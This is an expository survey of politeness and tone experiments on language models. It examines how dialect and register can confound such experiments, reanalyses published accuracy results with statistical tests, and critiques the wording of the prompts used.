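# Dialect and register confounds in studies of prompt sensitivity

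## What is a dialect or register confound in a prompt experiment?

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a language model's output or score when the wording of the prompt (the text a user gives the model) changes but the task does not. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older Meta model, and notes that paraphrases can change how models rank. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 models and found that larger and fine-tuned ones were less sensitive. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), however, later systems still react to phrasing, in new ways.

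Some studies of prompt sensitivity test the effect of courtesy. Experimenters put a polite, neutral or rude phrase (a tone wrapper) around a fixed test question and compare the model's accuracy with each.

Suppose an experiment tests whether courtesy affects how well a model answers questions such as how long a train takes if it leaves at 3:40 and arrives at 6:15. One prompt opens "Kindly do the needful and answer this question." Another opens "Answer this, and don't waste my time." The openings differ in courtesy, but also in the kind of English, because the first is Indian office English. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) gives "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" as a sentence common in Indian professional writing, and "Please complete the task & respond promptly" as what language models turn it into. Both sentences are polite, but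 the first would stand out in an American office. If the model does better with the curt opening over many such questions, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the difference in courtesy or the difference in the kind of English caused the improvement.

### Variety, dialect and register

Linguists call any recognisable kind of language a variety. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2025) treats a variety as a population of texts defined by who produced them, in what situation, and when. It can be as broad as English or as narrow as one politician's speeches.

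For Grieve and colleagues, a dialect is a variety associated with the social background of the people who use it (their nation, region, class or ethnicity). Kenyan English and African American English are dialects in this sense, and the term does not imply error. A register is a variety associated with a situation, such as exam questions, office emails or chat messages, and people of any background may write in all of these. Grieve and colleagues stress that dialect and register are independent of each other.

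The linguist Trudgill illustrates that independence in *Standard English*. "There was two eskers what we saw in them U-shaped valleys" combines non-standard grammar with technical vocabulary from physical geography (an esker is a ridge of glacial gravel). "The old man was bloody knackered after his long trip" is very informal, but its grammar is entirely standard. Trudgill uses "register" more narrowly than Grieve and colleagues do, for topic and activity only, and calls formality "style". The broader sense is more useful for prompts because an exam question and a chat message differ in both topic and formality.

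Trudgill argues that Standard English is also a dialect. It is the one that dictionaries and grammar books have codified, though the name does not imply that it is superior. Trudgill estimates that only 12 to 15 per cent of people in Britain speak it natively. Most benchmarks, the fixed question sets researchers use to score models, use its American and British written forms.

Dialect and register are independent in principle but hard to separate in practice. Trudgill observes that, by social convention, Standard English dominates formal situations, so a researcher who collects standard prompts from exam papers and non-standard ones from social media changes both dialect and register. Even a single word can be hard to classify, since "kindly" might mark Indian English, old-fashioned business correspondence anywhere, or both. Grieve and colleagues note that sociolinguists often treat dialect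 and register as dimensions of variation with gradual boundaries rather than as hard categories.

Register probably affects a text more than dialect does. Li, Dunn and Nini (2022), in *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages*, give the example of two people who each write a business email and chat with friends. Research on authorship suggests that the two emails will typically resemble each other more than either resembles its own author's chat. Li and colleagues also had to avoid the reverse of the problem in prompt experiments. They wanted to compare registers, and comparing British tweets with American web pages would have mixed in geographic differences, so for each language they took both from a single country. For studies of human speakers, *Situating language register across the ages, languages, modalities, and cultural aspects* similarly recommends observing the same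 people in several situations, so that differences between people don't affect the comparison.

Studies of prompts often use terms like "register" and "tone" more loosely. The benchmark in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) groups politeness, greetings, hedging and negative social framing under "social register". In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), one rewriting strategy changes an instruction's "tone" by putting it into legal, academic or casual language. Such broad categories are reasonable for a general stress test but much less useful for studying courtesy, because a legal rewrite can be polite or rude.

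### World Englishes

World Englishes is the study of the varieties of English established around the world, each with its own norms. Purdue OWL's *World Englishes* dates the formal introduction of the term to 1984 and credits the linguist Braj Kachru, who later sorted countries into three circles. In the Inner Circle, which includes the United States, Britain and Australia, English is most people's first language. The Outer Circle includes countries such as India, Nigeria and Singapore, where colonial rule brought English and people kept using it in government, law and schools. In Expanding Circle countries, such as China and Brazil, people learn English as a foreign language.

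The main criticism of the circles is that they group countries by colonial history and capture little about how people there speak. Bruthiaux (2003), in *Squaring the circles*, objects that the model ignores variation within each place and encourages overgeneralization. African American English, for example, is spoken in an Inner Circle country but is not the English used in the benchmarks. The circles are still useful as shorthand for whose norms are treated as the default. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, argues that both training data and evaluation benchmarks favour standardised Inner Circle English.

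### Confound, scope limit, non-equivalent measure

The complaint that a tone experiment is "too American" can mean at least three different things, and evidence that would settle one would not settle the others.

A confound is a second feature that changes along with the one under test, so that its effect is credited to the wrong cause. For example, in a test of politeness, the polite prompts might contain "do the needful" while the rude ones are in plain American English. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. Let *T* be whether a writer is polite, *Z* the other properties of the same text, such as its topic or brevity, and *Y* the outcome. *T* and *Z* typically go together, and both affect *Y*. The raw difference between polite and impolite texts, E[*Y* | *T*=1] − E[*Y* | *T*=0], therefore mixes the effect of politeness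 with the effects of the properties that accompany it. Dialect can be one of those properties, as in the example above.

An experimenter can test for a confound by changing the suspected feature while keeping the level of politeness constant. A simple first step is to compare the tone effect with the effect of an ordinary paraphrase. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), switching the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, while paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without the second figure, the first would look like sensitivity to gender. Similarly, a tone effect no larger than the paraphrase effect gives no reason to think that tone is special. A larger tone effect could still come from dialect. If the paraphrases are all in Standard English, a polite wrapper in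 Indian English could change more answers because of its dialect rather than its politeness. The informative baseline would be an equally polite paraphrase in Standard English.

A scope limit differs from a confound because the experiment itself may be sound. The effect is real for the variety tested but may be absent or reversed in others. For example, a study might find that rude prompts in American English raise accuracy, and someone might then pass that advice on to users in Lagos. Only repeating the experiment in the other variety can reveal whether the effect holds there. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) made that kind of comparison between languages and found that the best tone depends on the language, the model, and the earlier conversation. The best tone may also vary between varieties of English, but that is an inference from this result, not a finding.

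A non-equivalent measure is a label, such as "very polite", that means different things to speakers of different varieties. For example, an experimenter might use American ratings to decide which wrappers count as polite for Indian users. For *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) had people living in the United States rate more than 10,000 requests. These raters judged requests with "please" in the middle to be polite and requests that open with "please" to be slightly impolite. Raters in Delhi or Nairobi might disagree, and an experimenter can find out by having them score the same wrappers.

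Survey researchers formally test for measurement invariance, which means that a scale measures the same thing in the same way across groups. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* sets out three levels. Configural invariance requires that the same items measure the concept in every group. Metric invariance also requires that one step up the scale mean the same thing in every group, so that the effect of a step can be compared between groups. Scalar invariance further requires equal intercepts, so that people with the same underlying view give the same answer. A claim that one extra step of politeness helps Americans more than Indians requires at least metric invariance.

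Fixing one of these faults can cause another. An experimenter who removes "kindly" and "do the needful" from every wrapper eliminates a confound but also limits the finding to Standard English.

Whether a word is a confound also depends on what the experimenter wants to know. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) distinguishes the isolated effect of a feature, with the rest of the text distributed identically in both conditions, from its natural effect, which includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies it. A company that wants to know how its Indian customers' polite requests fare should include "kindly" in the test, because it is measuring the natural effect. The same word is a confound in a study that concludes that politeness lowers accuracy, since that is a claim about the isolated effect.

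### How a false tone effect arises

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when the prompt is in Standard English and 76% when it has features of another variety, and that tone has no effect. Suppose also that 70% of the polite prompts have features of the other variety, but only 10% of the rude ones do.

| Prompts | Share with features of the other variety | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
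| Polite | 70% | 0.30 × 80 + 0.70 × 76 = 77.2% |
| Rude | 10% | 0.90 × 80 + 0.10 × 76 = 79.6% |

Rude prompts score 2.4 points higher even though rudeness has no effect on the model's performance. This false effect equals the difference in shares multiplied by the gap between varieties: (0.70 − 0.10) × 4 = 2.4. It therefore can't exceed the gap, here 4 points, and it is zero if either the gap or the difference in shares is zero. The confound can also hide a real effect. If politeness added 2.4 points, the experiment would show no difference between polite and rude prompts.

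The error is systematic, so adding questions or runs would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Comparing prompts within each variety removes it. The polite and rude prompts both score 80% in Standard English and both score 76% in the other variety, so the tone effect disappears. Pryzant and colleagues use the general version of this calculation, which takes the difference within each group and then averages over the groups. It requires what they call overlap, meaning that each group contains both polite and impolite texts. If every polite prompt were in one variety and every rude prompt in the other, no later analysis of the scores could separate the effect of tone from the effect of variety.

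The 2.4-point difference in the example is within the range of published tone effects. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, tested four models on 570 questions and found spreads between the best and worst tone of about 1.3 to 12.5 points, depending on the model. With the imbalance in the example, a dialect gap of just over 2 points would produce the smallest of those spreads. The largest would take a gap of about 21 points, so dialect is unlikely to explain it on its own. Some gap is realistic, because models are known to misinterpret African American English, as De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*. But the 70% and the 10% are assumptions. The arithmetic shows how dialect could produce a tone effect, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies tone and English variety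 together to measure whether it does.

### Does a paired design remove the problem?

Defenders of the tone experiments have a strong reply, which is that a paired design uses the same question under every tone. Dobariya and Kumar changed only the prefix, so the topic, difficulty, answer options and English of the question itself cannot explain a difference between the polite and rude conditions. This is an advantage over comparing polite and rude prompts from real users, who may differ in what they ask as well as in how they speak. Any confound must be in the wrapper, which is often a single short sentence and may have little effect. A model that loses 4 points when a whole question is in Nigerian English would not necessarily lose 4 points when the only change is an added "kindly".

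These points are right, and they make a large dialect confound less likely, but they don't rule one out, because the experimenter is still changing the wrapper. Yang and colleagues call every such edit a "compound treatment" because politeness has to be expressed in particular words, which also have other properties. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) acknowledges this problem in its own politeness experiment, in which GPT-4-Turbo rewrote real prompts to change their politeness and as little else as possible. Length still tended to change, so the analysis kept only the 15,961 pairs that met a limit on it. Dialect is harder to measure than length, and a rewriting model won't necessarily keep it constant.

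Pairing has another weakness when there are few wrappers. If the same polite prefix precedes hundreds of questions, any oddity in it recurs every time, and averaging over the questions does not remove it. One of Dobariya and Kumar's "very polite" prefixes contains "kindly", which Navneet and colleagues count as a marker of Indian English. This proves nothing about Dobariya and Kumar's scores, since their other polite prefixes have no such marker.

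Whether a prompt experiment has a dialect or register confound depends on how its wrappers are worded. If the polite and rude wrappers are both in ordinary Standard English at about the same level of formality, a confound is unlikely, and the remaining concern is whether the result holds for other people's English. But if the polite wrapper comes from an Indian office letter and the rude one from American banter, they differ in dialect and register as well as politeness, and holding the question fixed does not remove that confound.

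## What have experiments on politeness and tone found?

How much a dialect confound matters depends on how large and consistent tone effects are. Published results conflict on whether rudeness raises or lowers accuracy. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Should We Respect LLMs?* that very rude prompts often lowered accuracy. In October 2025, Dobariya and Kumar found that rude prompts raised it, but when they asked the same questions again in February 2026, the tones ranked in a different order.

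### The 2024 results

Yin and colleagues tested prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese. Two of them wrote prompts at four levels of politeness, and native speakers of each language added levels in between to make eight. Native speakers then ranked the prompts in a questionnaire. The English prompts introduced 5,700 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The three models they tested in English are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

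| Politeness level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (most polite) | 60.02 | 75.82 | 55.11 |
| 7 | 58.32 | 78.74 | 55.26 |
| 6 | 57.96 | 78.56 | 52.23 |
| 5 | 58.07 | 78.21 | 50.82 |
| 4 | 57.86 | 79.09 | 51.74 |
| 3 | 59.44 | 73.86 | 49.02 |
| 2 | 57.14 | 76.56 | 51.28 |
| 1 (rudest) | 51.93 | 76.47 | 28.44 |

Llama2-70B's accuracy fell from 55.11 at the most polite level to 28.44 at the rudest, barely better than guessing. Almost the entire drop came between level 2 and level 1. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern, staying within three points from level 8 to level 2 and then dropping by five. Most of the loss therefore came from one wrapper, an outright insult, rather than from a steady decline as prompts became ruder. Some of the lost points may be refusals rather than mistakes, since Yin and colleagues note that models may decline to respond to very disrespectful prompts.

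GPT-4's scores show no clear trend with politeness. Its highest and lowest scores, 79.09 and 73.86, came at neighbouring levels, while the most polite and rudest prompts differed by only 0.65 points. With 5,700 questions, the 5.2-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is more than six standard errors, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain it. The wording at level 3 apparently lowered the score, but probably not because it was rude, since the two ruder prompts did better.

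Yin and colleagues also concluded that the best level of politeness depends on the language. GPT-3.5's results fit this conclusion, with its best scores at level 8 in English, level 5 in Chinese and level 2 in Japanese. But GPT-4 scored best at level 4 in all three languages, and its scores varied little with politeness in Chinese (by less than one point) and Japanese (by 2.4 points).

### Fifty questions, asked twice

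Dobariya and Kumar used a much smaller test of 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, written by ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Each question appeared in five tones, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered the full set ten times in each tone. Average accuracy rose with each ruder tone, from 80.8% to 84.8%, and eight of the ten pairwise differences between tones were statistically significant.

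In their May 2026 paper, Dobariya and Kumar report what happened when they ran the 50 questions again.

| Tone | GPT-4o, October 2025 paper | GPT-4o, February 2026 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The ordering was different in the second paper. Very rude prompts still scored highest, but their lead over very polite ones shrank from 4 points to 0.4. Neutral prompts fell from the middle of the range to the bottom. Very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in the first paper (*p* = 0.0024) but significantly better in the second (*p* = 0.023).

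The significant results went in opposite directions, even though the questions were the same and the model was nominally the same. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, or some detail of the test may have changed. Either way, the 2025 ordering doesn't look like a lasting property of GPT-4o. Dobariya and Kumar now attribute most of the variation in its scores on these questions to noise.

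The results for the other three models in the re-run don't support the original finding either. GPT-5-nano scored above 99% in every tone, which is too high to show an effect of tone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 97.2% and 99.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite varied more, from 84% with neutral prompts to 92% with very rude ones, but it also scored 90% with very polite prompts.

### Runs and questions

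The small *p*-values in the 2025 paper come from the choice of what to count as an observation. Dobariya and Kumar calculated one accuracy score per run, which gave ten scores for each tone, and then compared tones with a paired t-test:

*t* = *d* / (*s* / √10)

Here *d* is the average difference in accuracy between two tones, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference across the ten runs. Every run uses the same 50 questions, so *s* measures only how much the model's answers vary when it receives the same prompts again, not how much the difference would change with another 50 questions.

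The more repeatable a model's answers are, the smaller *s* becomes and the larger *t* grows, even if scores for two tones differ by only one question. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the extreme case. Its answers were effectively identical in every run, so *s* was zero and *t* could not be calculated. Dobariya and Kumar recognised this and compared tones question by question for that model on their larger test, but they kept the run-level tests for the other three.

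The exact McNemar test is a simple way to compare two tones question by question. It uses only the questions that the model gets right in one tone and wrong in the other. If tone has no consistent effect, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either tone.

A four-point difference on a 50-question test is two questions. If two questions flipped in favour of the very rude prompts and none flipped the other way, the *p*-value would be 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5, meaning that a split at least this lopsided would occur half the time if tone had no effect. This is the best case for the claim that rudeness helps, since three flips against one would give the same four points with a *p*-value of 0.625. Even with no flips the other way, it would take at least six flips, or 12 points, to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, so a test of this size was unlikely to detect a four-point effect.

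The run-level test can establish only that GPT-4o's accuracy on these particular questions differed between the tones at the time. Advice about how to write prompts has to apply to other questions, and for that purpose there are 50 observations, not 500.

Pairing controls for each question's difficulty, but the effect of a particular wording can still vary from question to question. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level science questions, 100 times per prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 points between these prompts on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Run-to-run noise does not explain differences that large over 100 runs.

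Across the full set of questions, the differences mostly cancelled out. Meincke and colleagues scored each model by how many questions it got right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. Five of the six comparisons between "please" and "I order you" showed no significant difference. In the sixth, GPT-4o mini scored about 6 points higher with "please" on the 51-run standard. GPT-4o scored 4 points higher with the order on the same standard, but that difference was not significant. Removing the instructions on how to format the answer had a larger effect than either opening. It lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 12.1 on the 100-run standard.

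*Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) later tested threats and offers of payment. It again found large swings on individual questions and no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit. A set of 50 questions will therefore tend to favour one wrapper or another by chance, and running the same set ten times does not average this out.

The same problem probably affects another result in the 2026 paper. Dobariya and Kumar report a significant tone effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash in 39 of 57 subjects, even though its overall accuracy varied by only 1.3 points. Each subject had ten questions, so the largest subject-level spreads, 18 to 23 points, amount to about two questions. They acknowledge that ten questions per subject is too few to generalise from.

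### Do larger tests find larger effects?

The main experiment in the 2026 paper used 570 MMLU questions and added two extreme tones, sycophantic and threatening. The gap between the best and worst tone was 1.3 and 2.05 points in two of the four models, but 11.1 and 12.5 points in the other two.

The large spreads came mostly from the added extremes, sycophancy and threats. Without them, the spread falls from 11.1 points to 4.4 for GPT-5-nano and from 12.5 to 6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. No model's score differed by more than 1.3 points between the ordinary polite and ordinary rude prompts.

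Still, some of these effects remain when questions are the unit of analysis. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 3.9 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, 6.7 points lower with threats and 10.4 points lower with sycophancy. All three differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its scores with polite, very polite and rude prompts did not differ significantly from its score with neutral prompts.

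Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions chosen in the same way. They wrote new wrappers of similar length for all seven tones. They also told the models to reason step by step before answering, whereas in their earlier work they had told them to reply with only a letter.

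| Model | May 2026: best tone | May 2026: worst tone | Spread | July 2026: best tone | July 2026: worst tone | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Neutral, 81.3% | Threatening, 79.3% | 2.1 | Rude, 89.0% | Neutral, 87.8% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | Neutral, 82.4% | Threatening, 71.2% | 11.1 | Very rude, 87.0% | Polite, 86.2% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Threatening, 90.7% | Neutral, 89.4% | 1.3 | Neutral, 90.1% | Rude, 87.7% | 2.5 |
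| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Polite, 73.0% | Sycophantic, 60.5% | 12.5 | Neutral, 88.3% | Rude, 85.3% | 3.0 |

The large spreads disappeared, and the best tone changed for all four models. The neutral tone went from best to worst for GPT-4o and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Threats had lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points in May but produced its second-highest score in July. Dobariya and Kumar had conjectured that this model treats threats as possible attempts to get around its safety rules and so has less capacity left for the question. If the model generally handled threats this way, they should have lowered its score in July as well, unless step-by-step reasoning somehow prevents the effect.

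Because the wrappers and the answer format changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects. But there is independent evidence that the answer format matters. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of 900 questions and tested seven models. When the models had to answer with one token (a word or part of a word), most lost accuracy, sometimes a great deal. When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. A model with room to work through a problem may recover more easily from a distracting prompt.

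Besides polite words, insults and strong profanity, Shimgekar and colleagues added random words such as "banana" and "giraffe" to prompts, a control that most tone experiments lack. In six of the seven models, the random words reduced accuracy more than the profanity did. GPT-5-nano, for example, scored 64.7% with no added word, 62.0% with profanity and 60.3% with a random word. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 59.1% to 46.9% with profanity and to 45.9% with a random word, but scored 59.9% with polite words. The paper emphasises that accuracy declines as toxicity increases, but the control suggests that much of the loss comes from having a stray word in the prompt at all.

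### How much difference would chance produce?

In the July experiment, Kumar and Dobariya report 25 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered correctly with the neutral wrapper and incorrectly with the rude one. The overall scores imply that 8 questions flipped the other way. An exact McNemar test on these counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.005, which is decent evidence that this rude wrapper reduced accuracy. However, these were the highest- and lowest-scoring of seven tones, and correcting for all 21 possible pairs raises the *p*-value to about 0.1.

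In total, 33 of the 570 answers flipped, or about 6%. If any two wrappers flipped about that share of answers in random directions, the standard error of the difference between two tones would be about 1 point on a 570-question test and 3.4 points on a 50-question test. Even if tone had no consistent effect, the gap between the best and worst of seven tones on 570 questions would typically be about 2 points.

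This estimate is crude because the flip rate comes from one pair of tones in one model. But it suggests that spreads of 1 or 2 points are unremarkable, while the 11- and 12-point spreads from May need an explanation.

One of the flips occurred on a question about the shape of a molecule, thionyl chloride. With the rude wrapper, the model miscounted electrons and chose the wrong shape. With the neutral wrapper, it reached the same wrong shape, then checked its work and corrected itself. This model's answers were 35% longer on average with the rude wrapper than with the neutral one, so the example is not good evidence that rudeness makes the model rush.

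Another question was missing the list of statements to choose from, and its text was only the words "Cultural homogenization". After the rude wrapper, the model replied that the answer could not be determined, which was marked wrong. After the neutral wrapper, it guessed what the list might have contained and happened to be right. Counting this difference as a loss of accuracy seems harsh.

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects, with wrappers modelled on those in Dobariya and Kumar's first paper. They used the question as the unit of analysis throughout, averaging the ten runs for each question and then comparing those averages between tones.

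Cai and colleagues found significant differences in 4 of 54 comparisons within single academic subjects. At a 5% threshold, about 3 would be expected even if tone had no effect, and they did not correct for this. After they pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, 3 of 18 comparisons were significant, and in all three the very rude prompts did worse, by 1.4 to 1.9 points. Gemini showed no significant effect in either analysis.

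The direction of the effect was more consistent than the significance tests imply. Very rude prompts scored lower than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and higher in 5. The comparisons aren't all independent, because each very rude score appears in two of them, but they still suggest that rudeness lowers scores slightly, often by about a point. This is the opposite of what Dobariya and Kumar first reported for GPT-4o with similar wrappers.

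### Effects on quality and length

Tone might matter more for open-ended questions than for exam questions with a single right answer. *No Universal Courtesy* scored open-ended answers from five models by averaging eight automatic measures of quality, including coherence, readability and toxicity. The prompts were in English, Hindi and Spanish, in five styles that ranged from friendly politeness to condescension. Each prompt came with no earlier conversation or after a polite or impolite one. The experiment produced 22,500 answers in total.

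The paper credits polite prompts with improving quality by up to 11%, but that figure matches the effect of the earlier conversation, not of the prompt's own tone. Llama 3, for example, scored 0.639 in English after a polite conversation and 0.578 after an impolite one, a difference of about 11%. Across all five models in English, the earlier conversation had a significant effect (*p* = 0.019), but the politeness of the prompt itself did not (*p* = 0.211). Even that effect is hard to interpret, because one of the eight measures is how closely an answer resembles what came before it.

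In Spanish the pattern was reversed. The prompt's style had a clear effect (*p* = 0.001), and blunt, challenging prompts scored 0.068 higher than friendly ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The test detected no effect from the earlier conversation. In Hindi neither had a significant effect, so the paper's advice to be deferential in Hindi rests on differences that could be due to chance.

These tests treat the five models as the sample. That suits a claim about language models in general, but it makes effects that vary between models hard to detect, and in English the effect of tone did seem to vary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with friendly politeness, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat with plain commands, Llama 3 with a blunt challenge, and Gemini-Pro with condescension.

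Tone has a larger and more reliable effect on answer length. In the July experiment, Kumar and Dobariya found that GPT-4o's answers averaged 223 tokens with the rude wrapper and 291 with the sycophantic one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 1,222 tokens with the neutral wrapper and 2,195 with the polite one. Companies charge by the token, so Gemini would cost noticeably more to run with the polite wrapper. It was also slightly less accurate with that wrapper.

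It isn't clear that courtesy caused the extra length, because the rude wrapper also told the models not to give any extra text, and the neutral one asked for a single letter. For this reason, *Does being rude to AI work?* (Bennett, 2026), a test of six models by the software company Arize AI, separates tone from instructions to be brief.

Yin and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern in news summaries. The quality scores of the English summaries hardly changed with politeness, but the summaries became shorter as prompts became less polite. In response to the rudest prompt, GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B wrote longer summaries again, but GPT-4 did not.

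### Newer models and ordinary users

The accuracy experiments above all used models from 2025 or earlier. There is less evidence on newer models, and some of it comes from spoken prompts. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested models that take spoken input and varied tone of voice separately from wording. Neither a frustrated voice nor frustrated wording detectably changed the style of any model's responses.

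Accuracy changed in at least one model. With neutral wording, a frustrated voice turned 36 of MiMo-2.6-Flash's wrong answers into right ones and 13 right answers into wrong ones. An exact McNemar test on those numbers gives a *p*-value of about 0.001, so this is unlikely to be chance, although the evidence is somewhat weaker because the result was picked out from several models. The design is useful for studying courtesy because, unlike a text experiment, it can change the tone while keeping the words the same.

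The tones with the largest effects are also rare in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified how users addressed the AI in 250,000 conversations. Users were blunt in 81.5% of them, giving short commands without softening, and neutral in 11.6%. They were polite in only 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%. Threats and extravagant flattery are useful for testing whether tone can affect a model at all, but we can learn little from them about the typical user.

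Tone seems to affect accuracy, but the average effect is small in most models. A few models have shown large effects, mainly with insults, threats or flattery, but the largest ones in the 2026 experiments did not recur when the wrappers and answer format changed. Whether a given tone helps or hurts also varies between models. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash got its best score with threats, while GPT-5-nano got its worst. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026), which tested models that grade search results, also found that the direction depends on the model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions against treating any single tone effect as a robust property of language models.

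## Whose English are the test prompts written in?

Yin and colleagues published their prompts in full, so anyone can see that a good deal besides politeness changed from one level to the next. The rudest English prompt contains a grammatical error, the most polite one makes the answer format sound optional, and a copy editor would correct several of the others. Published prompts can show which features vary together, but finding out whether any of them affected a model's score would take new runs with the wording corrected.

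### Eight levels of politeness

Each English prompt for the MMLU exam questions opens with a request, then asks for the answer's number, without reasons. The table shows these openings and the average politeness rank that native speakers gave each level in English and in Japanese, where 8 is the most polite.

| Level | Opening of the English prompt | Average rank, English | Average rank, Japanese |
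|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | "Could you please answer the question below?" | 6.80 | 7.74 |
| 7 | Same as level 8 | 5.97 | 6.92 |
| 6 | "Can you please answer the question down below." | 5.80 | 5.92 |
| 5 | "Please answer the question down below." | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| 4 | "Answer the question down below." | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| 3 | "You are required to answer the question down below." | 3.34 | 3.10 |
| 2 | "You answer the question down below." | 2.51 | 2.15 |
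| 1 | "Answer these question you scum bag!" | 2.00 | 1.18 |

Level 1 combines an insult, a grammatical error and a threat against giving reasons. The error, "These question", isn't evidence of a dialect, because learners of English, speakers of several varieties and people typing in a hurry all sometimes leave off plural endings. It isn't part of the rudeness either, since Yin and colleagues used the same insult without the error in another task ("Analyze this sentence you scum bag!").

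Llama2-70B's score probably collapsed at level 1 because of the insult and the threat, not the grammar. One of its published refusals cites threatening language and derogatory terms. Yin and colleagues also tested the model's base version, which lacks the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Its score fell only 3.5 points, from 54.72 at level 8 to 51.19 at level 1, while the chat version's fell almost 27. If the grammar had made the prompt hard to understand, the base version's score should have fallen sharply too. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers adjusted the wording for the base version.

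Other levels also depart from Standard English. Level 4 continues "Giving the number of the answer only", which has no main verb, and level 7 continues "Only have to provide the number", which has no subject. At level 2, "You answer the question down below" could be a blunt order or a description. This phrasing may be a result of translation rather than a sign of any English dialect. The two researchers who drafted the first versions were proficient in Chinese, Japanese and English and wanted the levels to correspond across the three languages. The Chinese prompt at level 2 also starts with "you", and the threat in the rudest English prompt closely matches the Japanese one.

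The wording of the answer-format instruction changes along with the tone. The level 8 prompt invites the model to "feel free to provide the number of the answer", while the other prompts instruct it to do so. Of the eight prompts, all but levels 8 and 3 include the word "only" when asking for the number. Those two prompts produced GPT-3.5's two highest scores and GPT-4's two lowest. Since they are far apart in politeness, the format instruction seems a more likely cause than politeness. However, the pattern rests on two prompts, was identified only after looking at the scores, and doesn't appear in Llama2-70B's results. Level 3's wording might also matter, because "You must follow the order" could mean obeying a command or going in sequence.

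In a separate test for social bias, the politer prompts, at levels 7 and 8, include the question "Could you please tell me how to analyze this sentence?", while the lower-level prompts are instructions to do the analysis. A difference in results between levels 6 and 7 could therefore come from the change of task.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it was extremely difficult to vary the prompts while preserving fine degrees of politeness. They ended up with one wording per level for each task.

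### How native speakers ranked the levels

The questionnaire was meant to confirm that the eight levels run from polite to rude. But raters ranked templates with placeholders such as "(Task Description)", not the prompts in the table, so they could not react to "these question" or "Giving the number".

If every rater had agreed with the intended order, the averages would be 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1. The Japanese averages come close, ranging from 7.74 to 1.18, while the English averages range only from 6.80 to 2.00.

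One possible reason is that some English raters misread the instructions, which ask them to arrange the "letters" of the sentences and then answer with numbers only. A rater who also got the direction backwards would rank the insult as the most polite sentence. If a share *p* of raters reversed the scale and everyone else gave the intended order, the average would be 8 − 7*p* for level 8 and 1 + 7*p* for level 1. The English figures put *p* at 0.17 and 0.14, or about one rater in six or seven. Some misreading is plausible, since it's hard to see why many attentive native speakers would place "you scum bag" anywhere but last.

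But reversed answers can't be the whole explanation, because they would shrink every step between neighbouring levels equally, from 1 to 1 − 2*p*, which is about 0.7 here. The actual steps are uneven: levels 7, 6 and 5 are only 0.17 and 0.34 apart, and then the average drops by 1.32 at level 4, where "please" disappears. The raters seem to have agreed that "please" makes a request more polite, but not on how to rank "Could you please", "Can you please" and plain "Please".

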